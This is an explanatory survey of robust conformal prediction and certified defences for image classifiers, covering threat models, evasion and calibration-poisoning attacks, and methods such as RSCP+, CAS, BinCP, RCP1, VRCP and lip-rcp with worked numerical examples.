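# Threat models and adaptive attacks in the evaluation of robust conformal prediction and certified defences

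## What do conformal prediction and certified defences guarantee, and against whom?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that expresses a model's uncertainty by returning a set of labels instead of a single one. This prediction set should contain the true label at a rate the user picks in advance, such as 90%. A certified defence is a classifier with a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the predicted class.

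Conformal prediction comes from statistics and deals with errors that nobody caused deliberately. Certified defences are a response to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda that a neural network labels "gibbon" after an attacker adds noise too faint for a person to notice. Robust conformal prediction combines the two lines of work and aims to keep the promised coverage rate even when someone tampers with the data. All of these guarantees have conditions, including a stated or implied description of an attacker.

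### Split conformal prediction

Papadopoulos and colleagues first described split conformal prediction in 2002. It is the simplest version of the method and a common base for robust versions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) presents it as a short algorithm. Here, n is the number of calibration examples and α is the error rate the user will accept.

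1. Divide the labelled data in two. Train the model on one part and keep the other, the calibration set, out of training.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that grows as label y fits input x less well. Compute it for every calibration example with its true label.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. This is the threshold.
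4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and return all the labels whose score is at or below the threshold.

For classification, one minus the probability that the model assigns to the label will do as a score. (Angelopoulos and colleagues use the negative of the probability, which yields the same sets.)

With 99 calibration pictures of animals and an error rate of 10%, the rank is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.85, a label enters the set whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 0.15. A new picture with probabilities of 0.55 for wolf, 0.30 for husky, 0.10 for coyote and 0.05 for fox gets the set {wolf, husky}. A clearer picture with 0.97 for wolf gets {wolf}.

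The 90% comes from ranking the new picture's score, computed with its true label, among the 99 calibration scores. If nothing distinguishes the new picture from the calibration pictures, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The prediction set includes the true label exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. The probability is exactly 90% when no two scores tie and at least 90% when some do.

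The n + 1 in the formula counts the new example along with the calibration examples. With 100 calibration pictures, the rank would be 91 (0.9 × 101 = 90.9, rounded up) and the coverage 91/101, or about 90.1%. With only eight pictures, the formula gives rank 9, but there are only eight scores, so the method has to return the set of all labels to guarantee 90% coverage.

The argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. A model whose scores carry no information about the true label still reaches 90% coverage by returning about nine in ten of the possible labels. A better model or a better score gives smaller sets. The 90% is also *marginal* coverage, an average over inputs and over the draw of the calibration set. Coverage may be much lower for some kinds of input, and Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*,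 cite proofs that no method can rule this out for arbitrary continuous distributions.

### Exchangeability, and how an attacker breaks it

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that nothing distinguishes the new example from the others. Formally, a sequence of random variables is exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool.

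The proof does not require independence. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two bits that equal (0, 1) or (1, 0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0, 0) or (1, 1) with probability 1/8 each. The bits are dependent, since they disagree three times out of four, but swapping them does not change their joint distribution.

In the animal example, the 100 scores have to be exchangeable. This is why the model isn't trained on the calibration pictures. A model tends to fit the pictures it was trained on better than new ones, so training on the calibration pictures would lower their scores and therefore the threshold.

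An attacker who alters the new picture breaks the symmetry that the theorem assumes, so the theorem no longer applies. The list now holds 99 clean scores and one altered score. Suppose the attacker adds noise to the wolf photograph. A person still sees a wolf, but the model's probability for wolf drops from 0.55 to 0.05. The score of the true label rises from 0.45 to 0.95, past the threshold of 0.85, and "wolf" leaves the set. An attacker who can do this to every test input reduces coverage to zero.

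The damage comes from treating calibration and test pictures differently, rather than from noise itself. If a user adds the same kind of random noise to both, the scores stay exchangeable. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) relies on this property to build robust sets from noisy scores. Robust versions of conformal prediction bound how far an attacker can move a score and widen the set to match, so someone has to decide how much tampering to allow for.

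Exchangeability can also fail without an attacker. Anderson and colleagues describe distribution shift, where the data at deployment differ from the training data, as when a model trained in a simulator is used in the real world. Such a shift is not chosen to cause errors, whereas an attacker picks the worst change available for each input. A test on a random sample of altered pictures can therefore show good coverage when a deliberate search for bad ones would not.

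### What a certificate proves

A certificate for an ordinary classifier concerns one input at a time. It consists of a radius r and a proof that the classifier F gives the same class to every altered input x′ within distance r of the original x:

F(x′) = F(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

The distance depends on the choice of norm. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) lists the usual ones. The ℓ0 norm counts the altered features (for an image, the pixel values), ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes, ℓ2 is Euclidean distance, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single feature. The certified set is a ball in one of these norms.

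The most flexible way to get such a proof is randomised smoothing. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times over, run the classifier on each noisy copy, and answer with the class that comes up most often. Call the probability of that class pA and the probability of the runner-up pB. The smoothed classifier then keeps its answer for every ℓ2 change smaller than

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

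Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The formula follows from a limit on how fast a noisy average can change. If the input moves by a distance d, then Φ⁻¹ of any class's probability changes by at most d/σ. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the same limit for conformal scores. In the example, a move of 0.64 changes each class's Φ⁻¹ value by at most 0.64/0.5 = 1.28. In the worst case, the leading class's value falls from 1.28 to 0 and the runner-up's rises from −1.28 to 0, so both classes have a probability of 50%. At any shorter distance, the leading class is still ahead.

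A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each lies between 0 and 1, an attacker limited to a radius of 0.64 could change one value by 0.64 or every value by about 0.012, which is roughly three steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A larger σ would increase the radius if pA and pB stayed the same, but they tend to change because the classifier then has to work on noisier images.

The exact values of pA and pB are unknown for a real network, so the user estimates them from the noisy copies. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the gap between certified robustness and practical security, gives the formula with a lower confidence bound in place of pA and an upper one in place of pB. Because these bounds are estimates, a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the user chooses beforehand.

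Two other methods can produce a certificate. Bound propagation passes a range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer and checks that every output in the resulting range gives the same class. Lipschitz-bounded networks have a known limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input, so a large enough margin between the scores of the top two classes guarantees that a perturbation of a given size cannot change the prediction.

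Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate's radius bounds the distance to the nearest *class-changing* input, and that the class predicted at the centre may itself be wrong. Their example is a classifier that gives the same class to every input with probability 0.75. At σ = 0.5 the formula gives every input a radius of at least 0.34, even though the classifier is useless. An input that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate, which then applies to the wrong class.

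Coverage guarantees a minimum average rate at which prediction sets contain the true answer, provided nobody has tampered with the inputs. A certificate guarantees that no attack within the ball can change the model's answer to a particular input, whether or not that answer is correct.

### The attacker as four choices

A ball of a given radius specifies how much an attacker can change, but not what the attacker wants, what they know or when they act. A full threat model specifies all four. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on predictive models along corresponding dimensions: goal, knowledge, capability and stage of learning. Its taxonomy is the reference vocabulary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

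Much of the literature uses "threat model" more narrowly. Zargarbashi and colleagues define it as the set of perturbations that the adversary can apply, and Chen and Liu equate threat models with attackers' capabilities. This is defensible for a proof, because a certificate for a ball covers every point in it, regardless of who picks the point or what they know. But an experiment tests only some of the points, and which ones depends heavily on the attacker's aim and knowledge.

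**Goal.** A prediction set gives an attacker more to aim at than a single label does.

| Goal | Effect on the output | Where it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the class | A classifier predicts a wrong label: any wrong label (untargeted) or one the attacker chose (targeted) | Accuracy under attack |
| Remove the true label | The prediction set no longer contains the truth | Coverage under attack |
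| Enlarge the set | Wrong labels enter until the set is of little use | Set size |
| Shrink the set misleadingly | The set suggests more certainty than the input warrants | Set size compared with the clean input, read alongside coverage |

Zargarbashi and colleagues concentrate on attacks that remove the true label from the prediction set, which is the natural choice for defending a coverage guarantee. But a coverage guarantee does not protect against attacks that enlarge the set, since a set containing every label has perfect coverage. Nor does it protect against attacks that shrink the set but keep the true label. If an attacker turns {wolf, husky} into {wolf} and the animal is a wolf, coverage is unaffected, but the user now sees a confident answer to an ambiguous picture.

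Vassilev and colleagues group attackers' goals into availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. Changing the predicted class and removing the true label from the prediction set are integrity violations. Enlarging the set also fits their definition, because the system then performs its intended task badly, but for the user an answer too vague to act on is closer to a loss of service.

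In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the full system, including its architecture, settings and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send queries and read the answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For a conformal system, full knowledge would also have to include the score function, the threshold and the noise level of any smoothing.

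White-box access lets the attacker compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the model's error. Black-box attackers can estimate the gradient from queries, or train a substitute model and attack that, hoping the attack also works on the original. Lack of access to the model may hinder attackers less than it seems, since Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. They call the white-box assumption very strong and justify it as a test against the worst case.

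An attacker's **capability** is what they can control or access, and how much of it. Vassilev and colleagues list control of training data, model parameters, test data and source code, as well as query access and "label limit", a restriction under which the attacker can alter training examples but not their labels. The amount must be given as a number, which for images is usually a radius. For binary data, Zargarbashi and colleagues count added and deleted bits separately. For a calibration set, they cap both the number of examples the attacker can alter and the change to each.

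In the NIST scheme, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish two stages, training and deployment. Split conformal prediction adds a calibration step between them, in which the model is fixed and the user computes the threshold. The scheme has no separate category for this step. Chen and Liu come closer to covering it, since they mention calibration among the adjustments developers may make to a finished model before deploying it.

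### Evasion, poisoning, adaptive and unforeseen attacks

An *evasion attack* changes the input at test time. Anderson and colleagues give the usual definition, in which an adversarial example of x for a classifier f is an altered input x′ within a small distance ε of x such that f(x′) differs from f(x). If the attacker aims to break the coverage of prediction sets, the equivalent is an x′ within ε of x whose set leaves out the true label.

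A *poisoning attack* changes training or calibration data. This definition is broader than NIST's, which limits poisoning to the training stage. Coverage does not depend on how good the model is, so poisoning only the training data will mostly make the prediction sets larger, as long as the calibration set is clean. Poisoned calibration data shift the threshold. If the attacker lowers it, true labels start to fall outside their sets, even though the model and test inputs are unchanged. Zargarbashi and colleagues use "poisoning" to mean an attack on calibration data. Some attacks change both training data and test inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data, then adds the same pattern to a test input to cause an error.

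An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Vassilev and colleagues treat it as part of white-box attacks and give it no glossary entry of its own. This is slightly too coarse for evaluation, because an evaluator can have every parameter of a model and still run a stock attack that ignores the defence. For instance, an attack on only the network underlying a smoothed classifier is white-box but not adaptive. An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, because the smoothed classifier averages its answers over such copies. Against a conformal system, an adaptive attacker would raise the true label's score until it passed the threshold, whether or not the top label changed.

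An *unforeseen attack* is one that the defence was neither designed for nor tuned on. The NIST glossary doesn't include the term, but Chen and Liu warn that robustness against known attacks may be a poor guide to robustness against "advanced and unseen" ones. A simple example is rotating a photograph by a few degrees, which changes nearly every pixel value, so the result can lie far outside an ℓ2 ball around the original even though the picture looks much the same. Cullen and colleagues name rotations and translations as attacks that the usual norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover.

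Real attackers use methods of this sort. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing-page detector that sent inputs it could not classify confidently to human analysts. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such inputs. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, not by solving an optimisation problem.

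Whether an attack is adaptive depends on what the attacker knows about the defence, and whether it is unforeseen depends on what the defender prepared for, though people sometimes use both words to mean a strong attack. Suppose a smoothed classifier has an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.64. An attacker who knows about the smoothing, averages gradients over the noise and stays within 0.64 is adaptive, but the designers foresaw this attack. A phisher who blurs a logo without knowing that any defence exists may be mounting an unforeseen attack, but not an adaptive one. An attack can also be both, as when an attacker reads that the certificate covers only small ℓ2 changes and therefore rotates the picture.

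NIST's publication page for Vassilev and colleagues still lists the March 2025 edition, with a June 2025 note about an error on the page with the index of attack types. That edition's vocabulary agrees with the one above on evasion. The two differ on poisoning, where calibration data must be covered, and on adaptive and unforeseen attacks, which an evaluation has to distinguish.

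## How are prediction sets protected against altered test inputs?

To remove the true label from a prediction set, an attacker has to push that label's nonconformity score above the threshold. The usual defence is to calculate the most that any permitted change to the input could raise the score, then raise the threshold by the same amount. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first method based on this idea with a coverage guarantee.

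In this threat model, the attacker can alter test inputs (evasion) but not the calibration set. A robust method has to keep the true label in the prediction set with probability at least 1 − α, even if the attacker replaces the test input x with any x′ within distance ε of it. Gendler and colleagues found that an attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, cut the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction from 90% to about 30%.

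### Bound the score, then raise the threshold

Suppose someone has proved that no change within distance ε can raise any label's score by more than M:

s(x′, y) ≤ s(x, y) + M.

The ordinary conformal theorem guarantees that the true label's score on the clean input is at most the threshold τ with probability at least 1 − α. If an attack can raise that score by at most M, the score on the altered input is at most τ + M with at least the same probability. Replacing τ with τ + M therefore keeps the promised coverage for any classifier and any such attack.

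In the animal example, the threshold was 0.85 and the clean wolf photograph had probabilities of 0.55 for wolf, 0.30 for husky, 0.10 for coyote and 0.05 for fox. If M were 0.08, the threshold would rise to 0.93, and the prediction set would include any label with a probability of at least 0.07. The clean photograph's set would grow from {wolf, husky} to {wolf, husky, coyote}.

The user cannot tell which inputs an attacker has altered, so the higher threshold applies to every input, and sets grow even when nobody attacks. The higher threshold also gives no protection against an attacker who wants to enlarge the set. If a score can fall by M as well as rise by M, an attacker might add any label whose clean score is at most τ + 2M. In this example τ + 2M is 1.01, so the bound does not rule out a set containing every label.

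M is hard to find. For an ordinary neural network, nobody knows a useful limit on how much a small change to the input can change the output. The methods below obtain one by adding noise, by analysing the network's weights, or by building a network with a known limit.

### RSCP: smoothing the score

Gendler and colleagues call their method randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP). It starts from any base score S between 0 and 1, such as one minus the probability of the label. It averages this score over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to the input, then applies Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution:

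s̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(average of S(x + noise, y)).

An ℓ2 change of at most ε to the input moves s̃ by at most ε/σ, by the same bound that gives a smoothed classifier its certified radius. So M = ε/σ, and the robust set includes a label y when s̃(x′, y) ≤ τ + ε/σ.

The transformation Φ⁻¹ makes the same value of M valid for every average score. With ε/σ = 0.5, an average score of 0.50 could rise to 0.69, but an average of 0.95 could rise only to 0.984. On the transformed scale, both are increases of 0.5.

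In practice, the method has three steps:

1. For each calibration example, make N noisy copies of the input, average the true label's score over them and apply Φ⁻¹.
2. Find the threshold τ from these values in the ordinary way.
3. For a test input, do the same for every possible label and keep those whose value is at or below τ + ε/σ.

The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works with any classifier. But if a classifier handles noisy images badly, its scores after smoothing are high and uninformative. Gendler and colleagues found that such classifiers often produced large prediction sets, so it helps to train the network on noisy images.

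### The Monte Carlo flaw

The proof applies to the exact average over all possible noise, which nobody can compute for a neural network. The software instead uses a Monte Carlo estimate, averaging over N random draws. Gendler and colleagues acknowledged this approximation and suggested bounding its error as future work. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) argues that without such a bound, the guarantee is invalid for the software.

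With 256 noisy copies, the standard error of an average of scores between 0 and 1 can be as large as 0.03, so an altered input's estimated score can exceed the cut-off even if its exact score doesn't. Yan and colleagues say that RSCP works well empirically, so measuring its coverage would probably not have revealed the mistake.

In their corrected method, RSCP+, Yan and colleagues use the estimate itself as the score. This avoids having to bound the error of every estimate, which is difficult because the bounds would have to hold for all the calibration examples at once. Conformal prediction allows random scores as long as the randomness is of the same kind for calibration and test examples, so the threshold is valid for clean inputs without any correction.

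What remains is to link the estimate for the clean input to the estimate for the altered one. The proof does this in three moves:

- from the clean estimate to the clean exact average, allowing for an error of b;
- from the clean exact average to the altered exact average, using the smoothing limit ε/σ;
- from the altered exact average to the altered estimate, allowing for another error of b.

The size of b comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random values is likely to stray from its expectation:

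b = √(−ln β / 2N).

Here β is the probability that the user accepts of an error larger than b in the relevant direction. A label k enters the RSCP+ set when its estimated score Ŝ satisfies

Ŝ(x′, k) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ + b) + ε/σ) + b.

Two of the three steps can each fail with probability at most β, so the user calibrates at level 1 − α + 2β instead of 1 − α.

### How the correction fills the sets

Suppose there are N = 256 noisy copies, β = 0.001, ε/σ = 0.5, and the threshold is 0.6 on the original scale from 0 to 1. Without the sampling correction, the cut-off becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) + 0.5) ≈ Φ(0.25 + 0.5) ≈ 0.77.

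With the correction, b = √(6.91/512), or about 0.116. The threshold plus b is 0.716, and Φ⁻¹(0.716) is 0.57. Adding 0.5 gives 1.07, and Φ(1.07) is 0.858. Adding b again gives a cut-off of 0.97.

If the base score is one minus the probability, each cut-off corresponds to a minimum average probability that a label needs to enter the set:

| Method | Cut-off | Minimum average probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
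| Smoothed score, no protection | 0.60 | 40% |
| RSCP | 0.77 | 23% |
| RSCP+ with 10,000 noisy copies | 0.81 | 19% |
| RSCP+ with 256 noisy copies | 0.97 | 3% |

(The table uses a threshold of 0.6 throughout. RSCP+ would in fact start from a slightly higher one, because it calibrates at 90.2% instead of 90%.)

The entire increase from 0.77 to 0.97 is an allowance for sampling error, since 0.77 already includes the full allowance for the attacker. If the classifier were slightly less accurate, with a threshold of 0.65 instead of 0.60, the cut-off with 256 copies would exceed 1. Every set would then contain every label, because no score is higher than 1.

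In experiments by Yan and colleagues, RSCP+ alone gave only trivial predictions, including full label sets, so they added two ways of changing the base score. Post-training transformation stretches the scale around the threshold so that fewer scores fall between the old and new cut-offs. It keeps the scores in the same order, so it would not affect ordinary conformal prediction. Robust conformal training instead trains the network to give true labels low scores after smoothing.

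With these additions, sets shrank by factors of up to 4.36 on CIFAR-10, 5.46 on CIFAR-100 and 16.9 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. If the ImageNet baseline included every label, the reduced sets would still contain about 59 labels. The transformation needs extra held-out data. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, point out that the transformation does not guarantee smaller sets, and that its benefit often depends on how well the extra data represent the calibration set.

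### Using more of the noisy scores

RSCP and RSCP+ keep only the average of the noisy scores. Zargarbashi and colleagues designed their robust sets, which they call CDF-aware sets (CAS), to use the whole distribution of scores. (CDF stands for cumulative distribution function.)

A bound based only on an average score of 0.6 must cover the worst case, in which 60% of the noisy copies score 1 and the rest score 0. At ε/σ = 0.5, the average could then rise to 0.77. If half the copies instead score 0.5 and half score 0.7, the attacker can increase the share of copies that score 0.7 from 50% to at most Φ(0.5), or 69%. The highest possible average is then 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.69, or about 0.64. With the same attacker and noise, a bound that uses the distribution of scores therefore allows a rise of 0.04 instead of 0.17.

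Real scores take many values, so CAS divides the range into bins, estimates the probability of a score below each boundary, and bounds how much each probability can change. It also corrects for sampling error, but at the calibration examples instead of the test inputs. A calibration example needs a bound only for its true label, whereas a test input needs one for every candidate label (1,000 in ImageNet). Zargarbashi and colleagues report that CAS is faster than Yan and colleagues' method and gives smaller sets. They also extend it to poisoned calibration data and binary inputs.

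*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) simplified the calculation with a method called BinCP, which counts how many noisy copies pass a test instead of averaging their scores. Stated for nonconformity scores, a label enters the prediction set when the share of copies scoring at or below a cut-off τ is at least p. Calibration sets both p and τ.

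Under Gaussian noise, an attacker can reduce the share of copies that pass from p to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ). If p is 60% and ε/σ is 0.5, the share can fall to 40%. The robust set therefore requires only 40% of copies to pass and leaves τ unchanged. Since p is the same for every input, the user calculates this bound once. The resulting sets are identical to those from a separate certificate at every point, provided that the certificate's lower bound is the inverse of its upper bound, as it is for Gaussian noise and ℓ2 balls.

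Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) say in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* that RSCP, RSCP+ and CAS need about 10,000 noisy copies of each input to return acceptably small sets, and that around 200 would be enough for BinCP to match CAS. With 64 or fewer copies, all the recent smoothing methods returned uninformative sets.

### RCP1: one noisy copy

The same paper introduces RCP1, which needs only one noisy copy of each input. RCP1 bounds the probability that the set covers the true label, so it does not have to estimate an average score.

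One method adds one random draw of noise to each calibration example and one to the test input, then runs ordinary conformal prediction. The scores are still exchangeable, so coverage on clean data is at least 1 − α, with the probability taken over the noise as well as the data. For a given test input, let g be the probability over its noise that the set contains the true label. If an attacker moves the input by up to ε, this probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − ε/σ), by the same smoothing limit as before.

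The value of g differs from input to input and nobody knows it, but the guarantee only needs an average. The function Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − ε/σ) is convex in g, meaning that it curves upwards. For a convex function, the average of the outputs is at least the output of the average. As g averages at least 1 − α, coverage under attack is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − ε/σ).

At ε = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, ordinary 90% sets built this way keep at least 78% coverage under attack. To guarantee 90% under attack, the user solves the formula for the calibration level, which gives Φ(1.28 + 0.5), or about 96%, and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged.

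RCP1's guarantee is weaker than the earlier ones in that it holds only on average over the noise. With the other methods, if the clean input's set contains the true label, the altered input's robust set does too, apart from the small allowance for sampling error. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that an adversary can break RCP1's coverage if the noise is fixed, so a user has to draw fresh noise, and the threat model has to assume that the attacker cannot predict it. RSCP+ depends on a similar condition, because Hoeffding's inequality requires the altered input to be chosen independently of the noise.

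Running RCP1 twice on the same photograph may also give prediction sets of quite different sizes. In tests on CIFAR-10, this variation was clearly larger than for BinCP with 150 copies.

In exchange, RCP1 is much faster than BinCP. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, RCP1 took about 2 minutes 46 seconds, while BinCP with 128 copies, which gives sets of comparable size, took about 5 hours 55 minutes. Both used a large pipeline that removes noise with a diffusion model and then classifies with a vision transformer. The paper does not claim that RCP1 beats BinCP when computing time is unlimited, since BinCP's sets keep shrinking as the number of copies grows.

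### VRCP: checking the network itself

Jeary and colleagues get bounds from neural network verifiers instead of noise. These programs calculate limits on a network's outputs over a ball of inputs. A complete verifier finds the exact highest and lowest outputs but is slow. An incomplete one, such as bound propagation, is faster and gives limits that are correct but may be loose. Their method, verifiably robust conformal prediction (VRCP), accepts either kind and has two versions.

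VRCP–I runs the verifier on each test input to find a lower limit on each label's score within distance ε of that input, and includes the label if this limit is at or below the ordinary threshold. Suppose an attacker alters the wolf photograph so that its probability for wolf falls from 0.55 to 0.05. The clean photograph lies within ε of the altered one, so a correct verifier's upper limit on the probability must be at least 0.55. The lower limit on wolf's score is then at most 0.45, and wolf enters the set.

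VRCP–C runs the verifier during calibration. It finds the highest score that an attacker could give each calibration example's true label, and sets the threshold from these worst-case scores. The worst-case scores of the calibration examples and the test example are exchangeable, so the test example's worst-case score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, the score under any weaker attack is too. Each test input needs only one ordinary run of the network, which suits systems that have to answer quickly.

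Neither version involves sampling error. Both work in any norm the verifier supports, including ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Jeary and colleagues also apply them to regression, where the prediction set is an interval. Earlier smoothing methods dealt with classification and ℓ2 attacks, but other kinds of noise can extend smoothing to other norms. The RCP1 paper, for example, reports results for ℓ1 attacks with uniform noise.

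VRCP scales poorly. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) state in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* that the computation needed for verification grows quadratically with the number of neurons and layers, and they could not run VRCP on ImageNet. In Jeary and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 0.02, the spread of VRCP's set sizes stayed close to that of unprotected conformal prediction, whereas RSCP+ gave much larger sets.

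### lip-rcp: a network with a built-in limit

A Lipschitz-bounded network has a known limit, L, on how fast its output can change with its input. Computing the smallest valid L for an ordinary network is NP-hard, and quick estimates are very loose. Massena and colleagues' method, lip-rcp, instead uses networks whose layers are constrained during training so that L is at most 1.

Their base score passes the network's raw output for a label through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how steep the curve is. The score changes by at most 1/(4T) per unit of change in the output, so with L at most 1,

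M = ε/(4T).

If T is 0.05 and ε is 0.02, then M is 0.1, which raises a threshold of 0.85 to 0.95. M is the same for every input and label, so the user can apply it at calibration or at test time with the same result. The calculation adds one multiplication to an ordinary run of the network.

The method requires a Lipschitz network, so a user has to train one instead of using any available classifier. Massena and colleagues note that attention-based networks, such as transformers, are generally not Lipschitz continuous. The guarantee covers only ℓ2 perturbations.

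### Norms, access and cost

"Outputs only" in this table means that the user can treat the network as a black box. N is the number of noisy copies.

| Method | Norms | Model access | Work per test input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSCP | ℓ2 | Outputs only | N runs; no correction for sampling error |
| RSCP+ | ℓ2 | Outputs only, unless the user retrains the network | N runs |
| CAS | ℓ2; others with suitable noise | Outputs only | N runs, plus score bounds if applied at test time |
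| BinCP | ℓ2; others with suitable noise | Outputs only | N runs; one certificate for all inputs |
| RCP1 | ℓ2; others with suitable noise | Outputs only | One run |
| VRCP–I | Any that the verifier supports | Full network | One run of the verifier |
| VRCP–C | Any that the verifier supports | Full network | One run; verification during calibration |
| lip-rcp | ℓ2 | Network with a known Lipschitz limit | One run |

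The next table lists set sizes from the papers by Zargarbashi and colleagues (the RCP1 rows) and Massena and colleagues (the others). The target coverage is 90% throughout.

| Method | Data | ℓ2 radius | Average set size | Measured coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RCP1, σ = 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 2.7 of 10 | 92% |
| RCP1, σ = 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 3.7 of 10 | 97% |
| RCP1, σ = 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 5.3 of 10 | 99% |
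| RCP1, σ = 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| RCP1 | ImageNet | 0.06 | 14 of 1,000 | 92% |
| RCP1 | ImageNet | 0.12 | 18 of 1,000 | 94% |
| lip-rcp | ImageNet | 0.02 | 111 of 1,000 | 97% |
| CAS, 1,024 copies | ImageNet | 0.02 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |

The prediction sets jump to include every label at a radius of 0.75 because the calibration set is too small. To withstand an attack of this size, RCP1 has to calibrate at Φ(1.28 + 1.5), or 99.7%. With about 205 calibration images, the threshold would be the 206th score (99.7% of 206, rounded up). There is no 206th score, so the method returns every label. More calibration data would give a usable threshold, though the sets would still be larger than at 0.50.

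On ImageNet, lip-rcp took 0.012 seconds per photograph and CAS took 7.92 seconds. Massena and colleagues ran CAS on only 500 photographs because it was so slow, and they used about a tenth of the noisy copies it reportedly needs. The result shows that CAS was impractical with this much computation, but not that its bound is poor.

RCP1's ImageNet sets are smaller than lip-rcp's at three times the radius, but the two papers use different networks, and a more accurate network gives smaller sets under any method. The same problem affects a direct comparison at small radii on CIFAR-10, where Zargarbashi and colleagues found smaller sets for RCP1 than the published figures for VRCP and lip-rcp. They used a vision transformer with 97.9% accuracy on clean images. RCP1's ability to use such a network is an advantage, but we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the difference in set size is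 due to the certificate and how much to the network.

The radii are small. On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.02 lets an attacker change a single pixel value by about five steps out of 255, and a radius of 0.25 lets them change every value by about one step. The radii reported for smoothing methods are typically about ten times as large as those for VRCP and lip-rcp, but a change of that size is still faint when spread over a whole image.

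### Measuring the damage instead of preventing it

Some users may prefer the small sets of ordinary conformal prediction and only want to know how low coverage could fall under attack. Gendler and colleagues bounded this by lowering the threshold by M and calculating the share of calibration scores that remained below it.

Massena and colleagues found a mistake in the proof. The theorem's coverage is averaged over all possible calibration sets, so it is a fixed number. The bound is computed from one particular calibration set and varies with it, so it can exceed the coverage it is supposed to lie below. They add that Zargarbashi and colleagues repeated the error in the CAS paper. The error does not affect the guarantees for robust sets in either paper.

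Their remedy is a separate evaluation set, drawn independently of the calibration set. Suppose that, with lip-rcp, the threshold is 0.85, the wolf photograph's true label has a score of 0.45, and no score can change by more than 5 per unit of distance. The true label then stays in the prediction set under any attack with a radius up to (0.85 − 0.45)/5 = 0.08, which is the image's safe radius. Every evaluation image whose set contains the true label has a safe radius. For any ε, the share of evaluation images with a safe radius of at least ε estimates a lower limit on coverage under attacks of radius up to ε.

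The estimate needs a correction for chance, and Massena and colleagues base theirs on the binomial distribution. Suppose 4,100 of 5,000 evaluation images (82%) have a safe radius of at least ε. If the user accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance that the bound is wrong, the guaranteed coverage is about 79%.

The bound holds for all radii at once, so the user doesn't have to guess the attacker's budget beforehand. This works because coverage limits can only get worse as the radius grows, and checking a finite number of points controls the whole curve. There is also a matching upper limit. On CIFAR-10, Lipschitz networks gave less pessimistic bounds than a verifier applied to a network it could handle.

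A user of robust sets chooses the coverage and accepts the resulting set size, while this audit keeps the sets small but limits the user to whatever coverage the bound supports.

### Successors in 2026

Recent work extends these guarantees to other kinds of error and tries to avoid raising the threshold. Conformal risk control limits the average of a chosen loss instead of the rate at which sets miss the true label. In image segmentation, the loss might be the share of a pedestrian's pixels that the system fails to mark. When Zargarbashi and colleagues adapted RCP1 to this problem on street scenes at a radius of 0.06, the area marked as possibly containing pedestrians grew from 19% of the image to 25%.

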